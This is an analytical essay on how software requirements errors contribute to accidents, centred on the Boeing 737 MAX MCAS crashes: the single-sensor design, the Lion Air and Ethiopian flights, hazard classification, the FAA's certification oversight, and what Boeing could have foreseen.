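In 1993 Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of software errors found during integration and system testing of two planetary probes, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary with the same title as her paper, gives 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo, meaning errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz found that these errors arose most often from differences between the written requirements and those the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.

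Her numbers are old and cover two spacecraft from one laboratory. They describe errors that testing caught, which may differ from those it misses.

Lutz later studied what happens after launch. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined how problems in flight had led engineers to change the software requirements of seven spacecraft. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that engineers on complicated projects go on learning about requirements after a system has entered service. A program may therefore meet every requirement its authors knew of and still lack one that it needs. (A model trained on examples may never have had a full set of requirements to begin with.)

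For airliners, Daniels and Tudor list accidents instead of giving a percentage. They know of no passenger aircraft destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly, but they know of several accidents in which the software met its requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, had deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot, knowing that one reverser did not work, pulled only the other reverser's thrust lever into reverse. Under one of the software's requirements, neither reverser could deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.

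This is good evidence that faulty requirements can cause accidents even when the programming is correct. It is weaker evidence of how common such faults are, because a list of destroyed aircraft would not include coding errors that testers caught or that did no harm in flight.

Daniels and Tudor want engineers to write better requirements using formal methods, which check a design or program by mathematical proof. They report a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick on six automotive functions containing 48 deliberate errors. A human reviewer, an existing software tool and a formal tool each found all 48. The formal tool took 60 to 80 percent less time and also found a 49th that nobody had planted. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes that tool, so other researchers should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it. A proof can show that the pump program sends its signal at 90, or that two requirements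 contradict each other, but it can show that the pump runs on only if someone has put that fact into the model.

### Whether MCAS met its requirements

The last accidents on Daniels and Tudor's list are the two 737 MAX crashes. They write that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but that the requirements caused full nose-down trim after an angle of attack sensor failed. Ladkin, Littlewood and Strigini did not dispute this statement, only the statistics.

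Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, contests this view in the same journal. He relies on a 2020 report for the US House Transportation Committee, which found that MCAS had not met Boeing's own design requirements. Two of these were that MCAS "shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it "shall not interfere with dive recovery". John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, had admitted that MCAS did not meet one of the two.

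The two sides mean different requirements, so they disagree less than they seem to. The pump program met its detailed requirement, to send a signal at 90 centimetres, but violated the more basic requirement behind it, that the tank must not overflow. Similarly, programmers can't code "no objectionable interaction" directly. Engineers first have to turn it into particular angles, speeds and limits, and they can get those wrong. Daniels and Tudor's statement appears to concern the detailed requirements for the software, while Appicharla's evidence concerns what Boeing required of MCAS on the aircraft. He gives no example of code that departed from the detailed requirements, so both claims can be true.

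The broader statements seem to have been more than aims, although the magazine Business Jet Traveler describes them as "internal design guidelines". The wording that Appicharla quotes uses "shall", which engineers normally reserve for binding requirements, and Boeing's chief engineer accepted that MCAS had fallen short of one of them. The same gap existed between the certification rules and the safety of the whole aircraft. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, the committee's investigators found that the US Federal Aviation Administration had judged the aircraft compliant with existing standards although it was "demonstratively unsafe".

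Appicharla also rejects better requirements as the remedy. He argues that they may be necessary but are not sufficient, because commercial pressure and weak oversight influence what engineers write down and which warnings they act on. This is a fair criticism of the advice to concentrate on requirements, but it does not show that the code was wrong. A paper about software statistics could also hardly be expected to cover Boeing's management.

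Anyone who says that MCAS did or did not meet its requirements should specify which requirements they mean. The choice determines whether MCAS failed under Leveson's definition, but not under Perrow's, which counts a faulty design as a failed component whichever requirements are meant.

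## How sensor, software, trim and crew interacted in the 737 MAX crashes

The flight recorders leave little doubt that on three flights MCAS repeatedly commanded the stabilizer nose-down because a vane on the left side of the nose was reading far too high. The first crew landed safely in Jakarta. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, and a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later.

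### Why larger engines led to MCAS

The MAX is a version of the older 737 Next Generation with larger engines. Because the 737 stands low on the ground, Boeing had to mount these engines higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings generate lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. Boeing discovered this effect during preliminary design, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

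The effect matters near a stall, when the wing meets the air at such a steep angle that it loses lift. As the nose rises toward a stall, the pilot should have to pull harder and harder on the control column, but the extra lift reduced that resistance. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically. The purpose was to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). Boeing first intended MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

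### The original logic of MCAS

In the version that Boeing first delivered, MCAS acted when three conditions held together:

1. A pilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off.
2. The flaps, which extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, were fully retracted.
3. The measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed.

MCAS then moved the stabilizer nose-down for up to about ten seconds. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), gives the rate as 0.27 degrees per second, so a nine-second command moved the stabilizer about 2.4 degrees. Once the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. If the vane kept reading high, the stabilizer stayed where it was.

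The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose and two flight control computers. The computers alternated from flight to flight, and MCAS used only the vane on the active computer's side, without checking its reading against the other vane's.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using those switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS gave another nose-down command. If the pilot trimmed a little too briefly each time, the uncorrected movement would add up. Suppose MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down in each cycle and the pilot moved it back 2 degrees. After five cycles, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees further nose-down than when it started.

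Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had removed the interruption because MCAS had to work while a pilot near a stall was pulling back. The remaining defence was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. On the previous generation of 737, one of these switches cut off only the automatic commands, but on the MAX, using the switches to stop MCAS also disabled the pilots' own electric trim.

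### One false reading, many effects

Shortly after Ethiopian 302 lifted off, its left vane's reading jumped to a false 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right vane read about 15. This immediately set off the left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the shaker continued until near the end of the recording.

The false angle of attack then made the captain's speed and altitude readings wrong, because the aircraft's computers calculate both from air pressure and use the angle to correct the pressure measurement. At one point the captain's display showed 308 knots while the first officer's showed the true speed of 332, and the captain's altitude reading was 1,000 feet too low. The messages IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerted the crew that the left and right instruments differed in airspeed and altitude.

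The same reading affected several other systems. A computer calculated a minimum safe speed that was much too high, and the autopilot lowered the nose to reach it. The automatic throttle stayed at takeoff thrust. The aircraft also rolled slightly from side to side, most likely because the false reading had weakened the system that damps such movements.

MCAS acted last because it operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. It moved the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilots had to pull back on the column to keep the aircraft level. The trim wheels in the cockpit are linked to the stabilizer and turned visibly as it moved, but automatic trim also turns them on ordinary flights.

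These effects called for three different procedures. The stick shaker called for the stall recovery, which begins by lowering the nose. The speed disagreement required the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the moving stabilizer required the one for runaway trim. The crew had to work out that the runaway trim was the most urgent problem, though none of the alerts referred to the stabilizer. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would do so promptly.

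The AOA DISAGREE alert, meant to warn pilots when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differed, did not appear in either crash. Boeing said in May 2019 that it had intended the alert for every MAX, but that the display software activated it only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Neither crashed aircraft had the gauge. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 but put off correcting it because it had decided that the missing alert did not affect safety. Unlike the MCAS code, which Daniels and Tudor say was correct, the display software failed to meet its written requirement.

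### The miscalibrated sensor and the flight that landed

Before the fatal flight, the Lion Air aircraft had shown faulty speed and altitude indications on the captain's side. On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle of attack sensor. The replacement was a used part that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated, and it read about 21 degrees too high. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but Indonesia's investigators could not establish that anyone had done the test properly.

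That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. The left stick shaker started as the nose came up for takeoff and ran for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS gave a ten-second nose-down command, and the crew trimmed the nose back up. After several commands, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. According to the NTSB, the captain moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT and then back to NORMAL, and the problem returned almost immediately. He moved the switches back to CUTOUT, and the crew trimmed by hand with the trim wheel for the rest of the flight.

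An off-duty third pilot was in the cockpit's spare seat. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that he had identified the problem and told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. The NTSB's account does not mention him and attributes the action to the captain, but the two versions are compatible, since he could have made the suggestion and the captain moved the switches. It probably helped that he had no other tasks and could watch the trim wheel, while the other two had to hold the aircraft level, talk to controllers and read checklists with the column shaking. In Perrow's terms, he supplied slack that a normal two-pilot crew does not have.

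After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. The aircraft's log did not include the continuous stick shaker or the runaway trim checklist, so the next crew had no record of how this crew had controlled the aircraft. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments and cleaned an electrical connector. This was a reasonable response to the recorded symptoms, but it left the faulty sensor in place.

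### Lion Air 610

The next morning the left sensor again read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker again started during takeoff. The first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed, and later asked about speed. These were sensible questions for a crew with conflicting instruments, but they didn't concern the stabilizer.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. When they retracted the flaps fully, the nose-down commands resumed.

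More than 20 nose-down commands followed in the next six minutes. The crew countered them with electric trim but never used the cutout switches. Near the end the captain handed control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs did not fully counter the last few commands. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Until then the crew had kept the aircraft flying by trimming the nose back up after every MCAS command. This took continual attention, and MCAS had no logic to end the cycle while the sensor read high. Neither pilot had learned about MCAS in training, and the flight manuals contained no guidance on it.

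### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian 302 had guidance that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a revision to the flight manual that described repeated nose-down trim after a false angle of attack reading. It told pilots to cut power to the stabilizer motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. It also noted that they could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column.

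The recorders stopped five minutes after the left vane's reading went wrong. The table lists the main events and the approximate stabilizer setting after each. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The aircraft had taken off with a setting of 5.6 units.

| Time since the false reading began | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:39 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt | Falls to 4.6 |
| 1:12 | Autopilot disconnects by itself | 4.6 |
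| 1:16 | First MCAS command, nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | Second MCAS command, about seven seconds; captain trims nose-up for nine | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | Crew cuts the power to the stabilizer motor | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 3:05 | First officer tries to turn the trim wheel by hand | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | Power is back on; two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
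| 4:37 | Fourth MCAS command, about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | Recorders stop | |

The captain's nine seconds of trim offset only about seven seconds of MCAS, so the stabilizer returned to where it had been before the second command, and almost all of the first command's effect remained. When the crew cut the power, they stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer far from where it should have been.

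For the next two and a half minutes the pilots held the aircraft up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. Turning the wheel was also difficult, because a pilot who did so had less strength for the column.

With the nose still too low, the captain said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder captured a click like the sound of the cutout switches. The crew tried to engage the autopilot, but it did not engage. The two short trim inputs at this point did not move the stabilizer noticeably, but they reset MCAS, which activated five seconds later. Within seconds the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots, and all 157 people on board died.

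### Why the trim wheel was so hard to turn

The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. On Ethiopian 302, the stabilizer was pushing the nose down while the pilots used the elevators to pull it up. The opposing forces put a heavy load on the screw that sets the stabilizer's angle. An electric motor can usually turn the screw against that load, but a pilot using the trim wheel has to supply the force by hand.

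The load also grows with speed, because the force of the air on a surface at a given angle rises roughly with the square of the airspeed. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots when MCAS first acted. With the engines still at takeoff thrust, it had reached about 367 knots shortly before the crew restored the power, which is above the 737's maximum operating speed of 340 knots. At that speed, the force for a given angle was almost twice as great ((367/267)² ≈ 1.9).

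Pilots of early 737s learned to work around the problem by briefly letting go of the column to relieve the load, turning the trim wheel while the nose dropped, and then pulling up again. The plane lost height each time. About half a minute before the first officer tried the wheel, Ethiopian 302 was only some 3,100 feet above the airfield, and its pilots were already struggling to keep the nose up.

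This explains much of the difference between the two crews that used the cutout switches. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had countered several MCAS commands before cutting the power for good. The Ethiopian crew cut it sooner, 38 seconds after the first command, but by then the stabilizer was badly out of position and the speed was rising. Because they took the best-known step of the procedure so promptly, they were in a worse state than if they had first trimmed for longer.

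### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

When the EAIB published its final report in December 2022, the American investigators and their French counterparts at the BEA disputed its explanation of why the vane had failed and its account of what the pilots had done. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* notes that they agreed with the EAIB about MCAS's role.

The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off. BEA investigators cite the sensor manufacturer's wind-tunnel tests, modelling and analysis of how the sensor could break. The manufacturer concluded that no other scenario fitted the data. Ethiopian officials replied that they had found no evidence of a bird strike, according to WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash* (2022). The EAIB report emphasizes electrical and flight-control faults that began 18 days after the aircraft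 was delivered, and says a bird cannot explain them.

The case for an impact is stronger. A bird strike need not account for the earlier faults, which may have had nothing to do with the crash. These included brief fluctuations in the altitude readings in December, which did not recur after maintenance, and a dead power outlet in the cockpit in early March. An electrical fault would have to account for the angle-of-attack reading jumping by tens of degrees within a second. An impact that tore off the vane and cut its heater wires explains both the jump and the anti-ice warning that came on about four seconds later. However, the sensor's manufacturer had an interest in the result of its tests, so it would have been better if someone independent had repeated them.

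The BEA's objections about the crew begin with what happened before MCAS acted. The pilots did not complete the stall procedure or start the one for unreliable airspeed, and they probably never noticed the speed and altitude messages. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, even though turning it off is part of the stall procedure. Later he used too little electric trim and left the thrust at its takeoff setting, which the BEA argues together made the forces on both the column and the trim wheel unmanageable. The first officer had 361 total flight hours, and the BEA thinks he was overwhelmed from the first warning.

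Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB maintained a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The NTSB also called the EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months before the crash. The pilots had received written instructions but no formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the material electronically, and the BEA says the airline could not tell whether its crews had read and understood it.

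The transcript suggests that some of the information had reached the crew. The inexperienced first officer called for the cutout switches 13 seconds after the second MCAS command began. He made the right diagnosis with the stick shaker running and a ground-proximity warning sounding. The crew seems to have missed the advice to trim before using the switches.

Even if a crew could have recovered the aircraft, this crew should not necessarily have been expected to. The EAIB was wrong to leave the pilots' actions largely unexplained, since the thrust and the trim made a real difference. But crew error alone is a poor explanation. The pilots on all three flights faced the same kind of false reading, and the NTSB's 2019 report found that they responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It added that the crews in both crashes lacked tools to identify the most effective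 response.

Each of the main parties also had some stake in the outcome. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the NTSB took part because an American company had built the aircraft.

### How many failures were there?

On each flight, false readings from the left sensor caused the stick shaker, the false speeds and altitudes, and the MCAS commands. Counting each of these as a failed part would be like counting three failures when one maintenance mistake made all three engines of the L-1011 lose oil. If only broken devices count as failures, each crash began with one failure, so neither could be a system accident in Perrow's sense.

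Applying Perrow's DEPOSE categories gives a much longer list. Indonesia's final report of October 2019 lists nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610. The table summarizes these factors and assigns each to the closest category. The investigators did not make these assignments.

| Contributing factor | Closest DEPOSE category |
|---|---|
| Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond proved wrong | Design |
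| Those assumptions and an incomplete review of cockpit effects made one sensor seem acceptable | Design |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | Design |
| Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS | Procedures |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work | Design |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor | Equipment |
| The installation test did not reveal the miscalibration | Procedures |
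| The log omitted the stick shaker and the runaway trim checklist | Operators |
| The crew could not manage the alerts, the MCAS commands and the radio calls | Operators |

Some of the nine factors are connected. The first three describe one chain of reasoning, which ended in the decision to rely on a single sensor. The last is partly a result of the others, because the false reading created most of the workload. Still, several of the failures did not cause one another. A mechanic in Florida set a sensor wrongly, Boeing let one sensor control the stabilizer, a programmer's mistake disabled an alert, and a crew left important symptoms out of a log.

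Nurcahyo Utomo, one of the investigators, claimed that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine contributing factors had been absent. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, quotes him alongside the report's weaker definition of a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The definition is more believable than Utomo's claim. If the log had been complete, engineers might still have missed the sensor fault, and a crew that knew about MCAS might still have lost control, as the crew in Ethiopia did.

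The list of failures for Ethiopian 302 is shorter. Nobody had miscalibrated its sensor or left MCAS out of the log. If the NTSB and the BEA are right, the initial failure was environmental, a bird striking the sensor. Boeing's reliance on one sensor was a second, independent failure. The missing alert was a third, though it probably mattered less than on the Lion Air aircraft, where a report of the alert could have led engineers to the faulty part. The airline's reliance on unverified reading by its pilots might count as a failure of procedures. The pilots' errors are harder to count separately, because the same broken vane had set off the alarms and left the engines at high thrust.

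By Perrow's definitions, at least two parts failed independently in each crash. But this conclusion depends heavily on counting the design of MCAS as a failed part. Perrow's treatment of the tanker fire suggests that the design counts as a failure only if Boeing had a reason, before the crashes, to stop MCAS from relying on one sensor.

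## What Boeing and the regulator foresaw about MCAS

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake, but not everything else the pilots would see, hear and feel if the cause was a false angle of attack reading. Boeing anticipated part of what happened on the three flights, and the question is how hard it would have been to foresee the rest.

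### How a hazard classification sets the protection

A manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner works out how each function could go wrong and rates how serious the result would be. This rating, called the hazard classification, determines what the equipment, procedures and training have to achieve. The NTSB lists four levels: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing used "major" for a hazard that had a remote probability and could reduce control of the aircraft, remove some redundancy or add to the crew's workload.

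The usual limits are about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours for a hazard classed as "major", one in 10 million for "hazardous" and one in a billion for "catastrophic". A single failure must also not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor vane gives a false high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. If MCAS relies on one vane, it will activate falsely at the same rate, which is acceptable for a major hazard but 5,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. If MCAS activates only when both vanes read high, and the vanes fail independently, both will give false readings in the same hour about once in 40 billion hours.

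Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as the system allowed. Under that rating, one angle-of-attack vane could be enough to supply MCAS. Indonesia's investigators listed Boeing's assumptions among the reasons that a single sensor had seemed acceptable.

The rating in turn depended on how the pilots responded. A false activation meant some extra work if they countered the movement promptly, but it could cause a crash if they did not, and a risk that severe would have made a single vane unacceptable. MCAS had no second sensor to check the first, so it relied on the pilots as its backup.

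### What Boeing tested in the simulator

Pilots assessed the hazard for Boeing in an engineering flight simulator. The engineers made the stabilizer move at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and tell that the nose was going down. The engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading because, as Boeing told the NTSB, they wanted to know how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause. The pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no warnings that the airspeed or altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's safety assessment of the trim system also left out these effects.

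A stabilizer can run away for several reasons, and a single test that ignores the cause can cover them all only if they look the same from the cockpit. A false angle of attack reading also set off alarms that called for other procedures, while the pilots in the simulator had only the runaway stabilizer to diagnose.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on several assumptions, based on FAA guidance. Four of them were:

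1. Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the column, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorized for the failure.

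Boeing also explained in 2019 why these assumptions had led to a rating of major. It expected pilots to be able to return to level flight with the column alone, or with trim, and to recognize continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, which are harder to recognize than continuous movement. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed these repeated commands as the second safety issue, after the use of a single sensor. The pilots of Ethiopian 302 could hold the aircraft up with the column only by pulling very hard.

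### The changes of 2016

Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The largest movement MCAS could command at one time went from 0.6 degrees to about 2.5.

The revised MCAS needed a larger movement because the air pushes on the tail with much less force at low speed. At half the speed, the stabilizer has to move about four times as far to have the same effect. But the larger movement made a false activation more dangerous. At the rate recorded on Ethiopian 302, the stabilizer takes a little over two seconds to move 0.6 degrees and about nine to move 2.5 degrees. The original MCAS would have finished its movement before most pilots had reacted, but with the revised version, a pilot who reacted slowly had a larger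 movement to correct.

Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change by having pilots evaluate the new version in a motion simulator, and the classification stayed at major. Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts* dates the tests without cockpit alerts to 2016, so Boeing seems to have left the alerts out again when it repeated the assessment.

After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel, led by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart, had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In his covering letter, Hart describes MCAS as changing from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and asks whether poor communication had kept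 anyone from examining the consequences.

The panel found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS and had not consistently updated the hazard assessment. This is compatible with the NTSB's account, because Boeing could have repeated the simulator evaluation and still left the FAA with documents describing an earlier design.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a new airliner on its behalf, and a small FAA office supervises them. In his essay *The Case of the 737 MAX*, Travis (2019), a pilot and software developer, attributes this practice to pay, because manufacturers could offer engineers more than the FAA could. He considers it less sinister than it sounds, since nobody in the industry wants a crash, but he thinks a tired engineer may accept a colleague's assurance too easily.

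The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for delegating a high percentage of the approvals on the MAX while knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world. The FAA's supervising office may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

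Even an experienced engineer would have had trouble finding the problem in the paperwork. Boeing did not present MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted, and the information was spread over many of them. During certification, MCAS also disappeared from the draft of the manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of it. (What Boeing employees told that board later became the subject of a fraud case.)

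The FAA's ignorance helps to explain why it did not intervene, but it does little to excuse Boeing, which had written the documents.

### Evidence that Boeing could have found the danger

In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle of attack sensor. A column in the magazine Communications of the ACM states that Boeing had documented the vulnerability that year, but the column is not a careful source on the crashes. It dates the second one to January 2019 and calls its crew Egyptian. The engineer's question still shows that, three years before the first crash, someone at Boeing had thought of the connection between a single sensor and MCAS that started both accidents.

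Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines this test. The magazine column mentions a 2018 Boeing memo that allowed pilots four seconds to recognize the problem. If a four-second response leads to a major hazard and a ten-second response to a catastrophic one, the classification depends on a difference of six seconds. One slow response does not show what a typical crew would do, but test pilots are presumably quicker than most at diagnosing a fault, and this one had no false stall warning to distract him.

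The effect of several alarms at once was also already known. The NTSB cites 1996 FAA research that found secondary warnings could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. In 2012, when the MAX was in early development, French investigators concluded that the succession of failure messages had not helped the crew to diagnose the problem or choose a procedure. The parallel with a faulty vane on the MAX is close, because in both cases one kind of sensor failed and many messages followed.

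A federal rule also required manufacturers to analyze the warnings a crew would receive, the action it would have to take and its ability to detect the fault. Boeing's engineers could have complied without predicting the whole course of either flight. They could have fed a false angle of attack into a simulator that reproduced the other effects of the false reading and watched what the pilots did. The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had not applied, or had only partly applied, some methods available at the time for examining how systems and people interact.

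Comparing two instruments before acting was also a familiar and inexpensive safeguard. Travis had recently fitted his 1979 Cessna with a new autopilot, costing about $20,000, that switches itself off and alerts the pilot if its sources of attitude information disagree. An airliner needs far more testing than a Cessna, and switching a function off can create hazards of its own.

### The case for an honest mistake

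The FAA's guidance supported Boeing's most important assumption. In a 2012 guide to flight testing, the FAA wrote that when control forces are heavy after a failure, "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to relieve them. Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls on all its models. The NTSB's chairman told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019) that the FAA had approved these assumptions and used them for MCAS.

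There was also no accepted method for checking such assumptions. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The NTSB thought better methods had probably become available by 2019, but the FAA still did not require them.

The rules for modified aircraft also encouraged people to look at changes one at a time. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to assess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. The process worked for separate changes but was poor at detecting their combined effect.

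No single group seems to have understood the whole design. Boeing did not tell some of its test pilots how fast or how far MCAS could lower the nose, or that it relied on one sensor. According to the House committee's staff, even the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. This makes it less likely that a few people knew exactly what would happen and went ahead anyway.

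In Downer's terms, the honest-mistake defence would make the Lion Air crash an epistemic accident, in which the false belief was that pilots would respond immediately. The belief was widespread and officially approved, but that does not make it reasonable under Downer's definition. Tests available at the time could have shown that it was false, and the slow response in 2012 was evidence against it. The FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to rely on pilots partly because manufacturers were supposed to have shown that their controls and warnings minimized crew errors. Boeing had not examined the combination of warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading would produce, so it had not justified the assumption in this case.

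The defence is stronger against a charge of deliberate recklessness than against one of preventable error. Much of what Boeing did was normal practice, but that practice was not good enough for a function like MCAS.

### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash on 29 October 2018, it was clear without further simulator tests that a false reading could make MCAS push an aircraft into a dive. The FAA warned pilots of this danger in an order on 7 November but did not name MCAS. Even after the order, one American pilot complained that the flight manual was still inadequate because it did not explain the systems that made the MAX different.

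Some pilots also reported that the MAX had unexpectedly pitched down after takeoff. In at least two of these reports, the crew had just switched on the autopilot, and MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. Although people have treated these two reports as warnings about MCAS, they are not good evidence that regulators ignored further MCAS activations.

The FAA's risk estimate is much better evidence. In December 2018, its analysts applied the agency's standard method for assessing a known defect in airliners already in service. They estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The figure became public at a congressional hearing a year later. The House committee's report calls the episode "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

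A regulator could honestly have concluded from the estimate that a temporary measure would be enough, even though the estimate looks damning. It covered a growing fleet over decades, and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying at the time, so it implied only a small chance of another crash in the months Boeing needed to change the software. It also assumed that nobody would correct the defect, but Boeing was already working on a correction and pilots had new instructions.

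However, such an estimate depends on an assumption about how often crews will recover, and the Lion Air crash had just cast doubt on the existing one. The estimate was therefore uncertain, and the MAX had been in passenger service for only 17 months before the crash, so the FAA had good reason to ground the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software. The international panel looked only briefly at events after certification, but it recommended that the FAA review how it analyzes risk and takes interim action after a fatal crash.

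Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later told Congress that the company would have decided differently if it had known what it later learned. His claim is easier to accept for the years of design than for these months, when Boeing already knew that the sensor, MCAS and a confused crew could together destroy an aircraft.

### Three readings of the MAX

The MAX can be presented as a textbook case of Perrow's theory. Boeing moved the engines forward, which linked propulsion to the aircraft's tendency to pitch up in a new way. To compensate, it added MCAS, which linked a small vane to the stabilizer. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft easier to handle, but it also gave a failure a new way to spread and left the crew little time to work out what was happening.

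This describes the aircraft well, but it does not show what kind of accident occurred. Perrow explains where system accidents are possible, but component failure accidents happen in the same systems. Adding commercial pressure, poor training and weak oversight as causes also makes the argument less convincing. These may well have contributed, but they resemble the mistakes that led Perrow to exclude Challenger and Bhopal from system accidents.

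Travis uses "normal failure" to mean that failures become more normal as systems become more complex, until extra safety equipment does more harm than good. This is close to Perrow's warning about safety devices, but Perrow meant something else by "normal". Travis also calls the Challenger disaster a textbook normal failure, which Perrow did not. But he argues for a different conclusion in most of his essay. He calls the missing comparison between sensors a fundamental design defect that even the most junior engineers should have rejected. If so, the aircraft's complexity is not the main explanation. In April 2019, Travis also believed that nobody involved with the software had raised the question of a second sensor, but at least one Boeing engineer had asked about the danger of relying on a single sensor.

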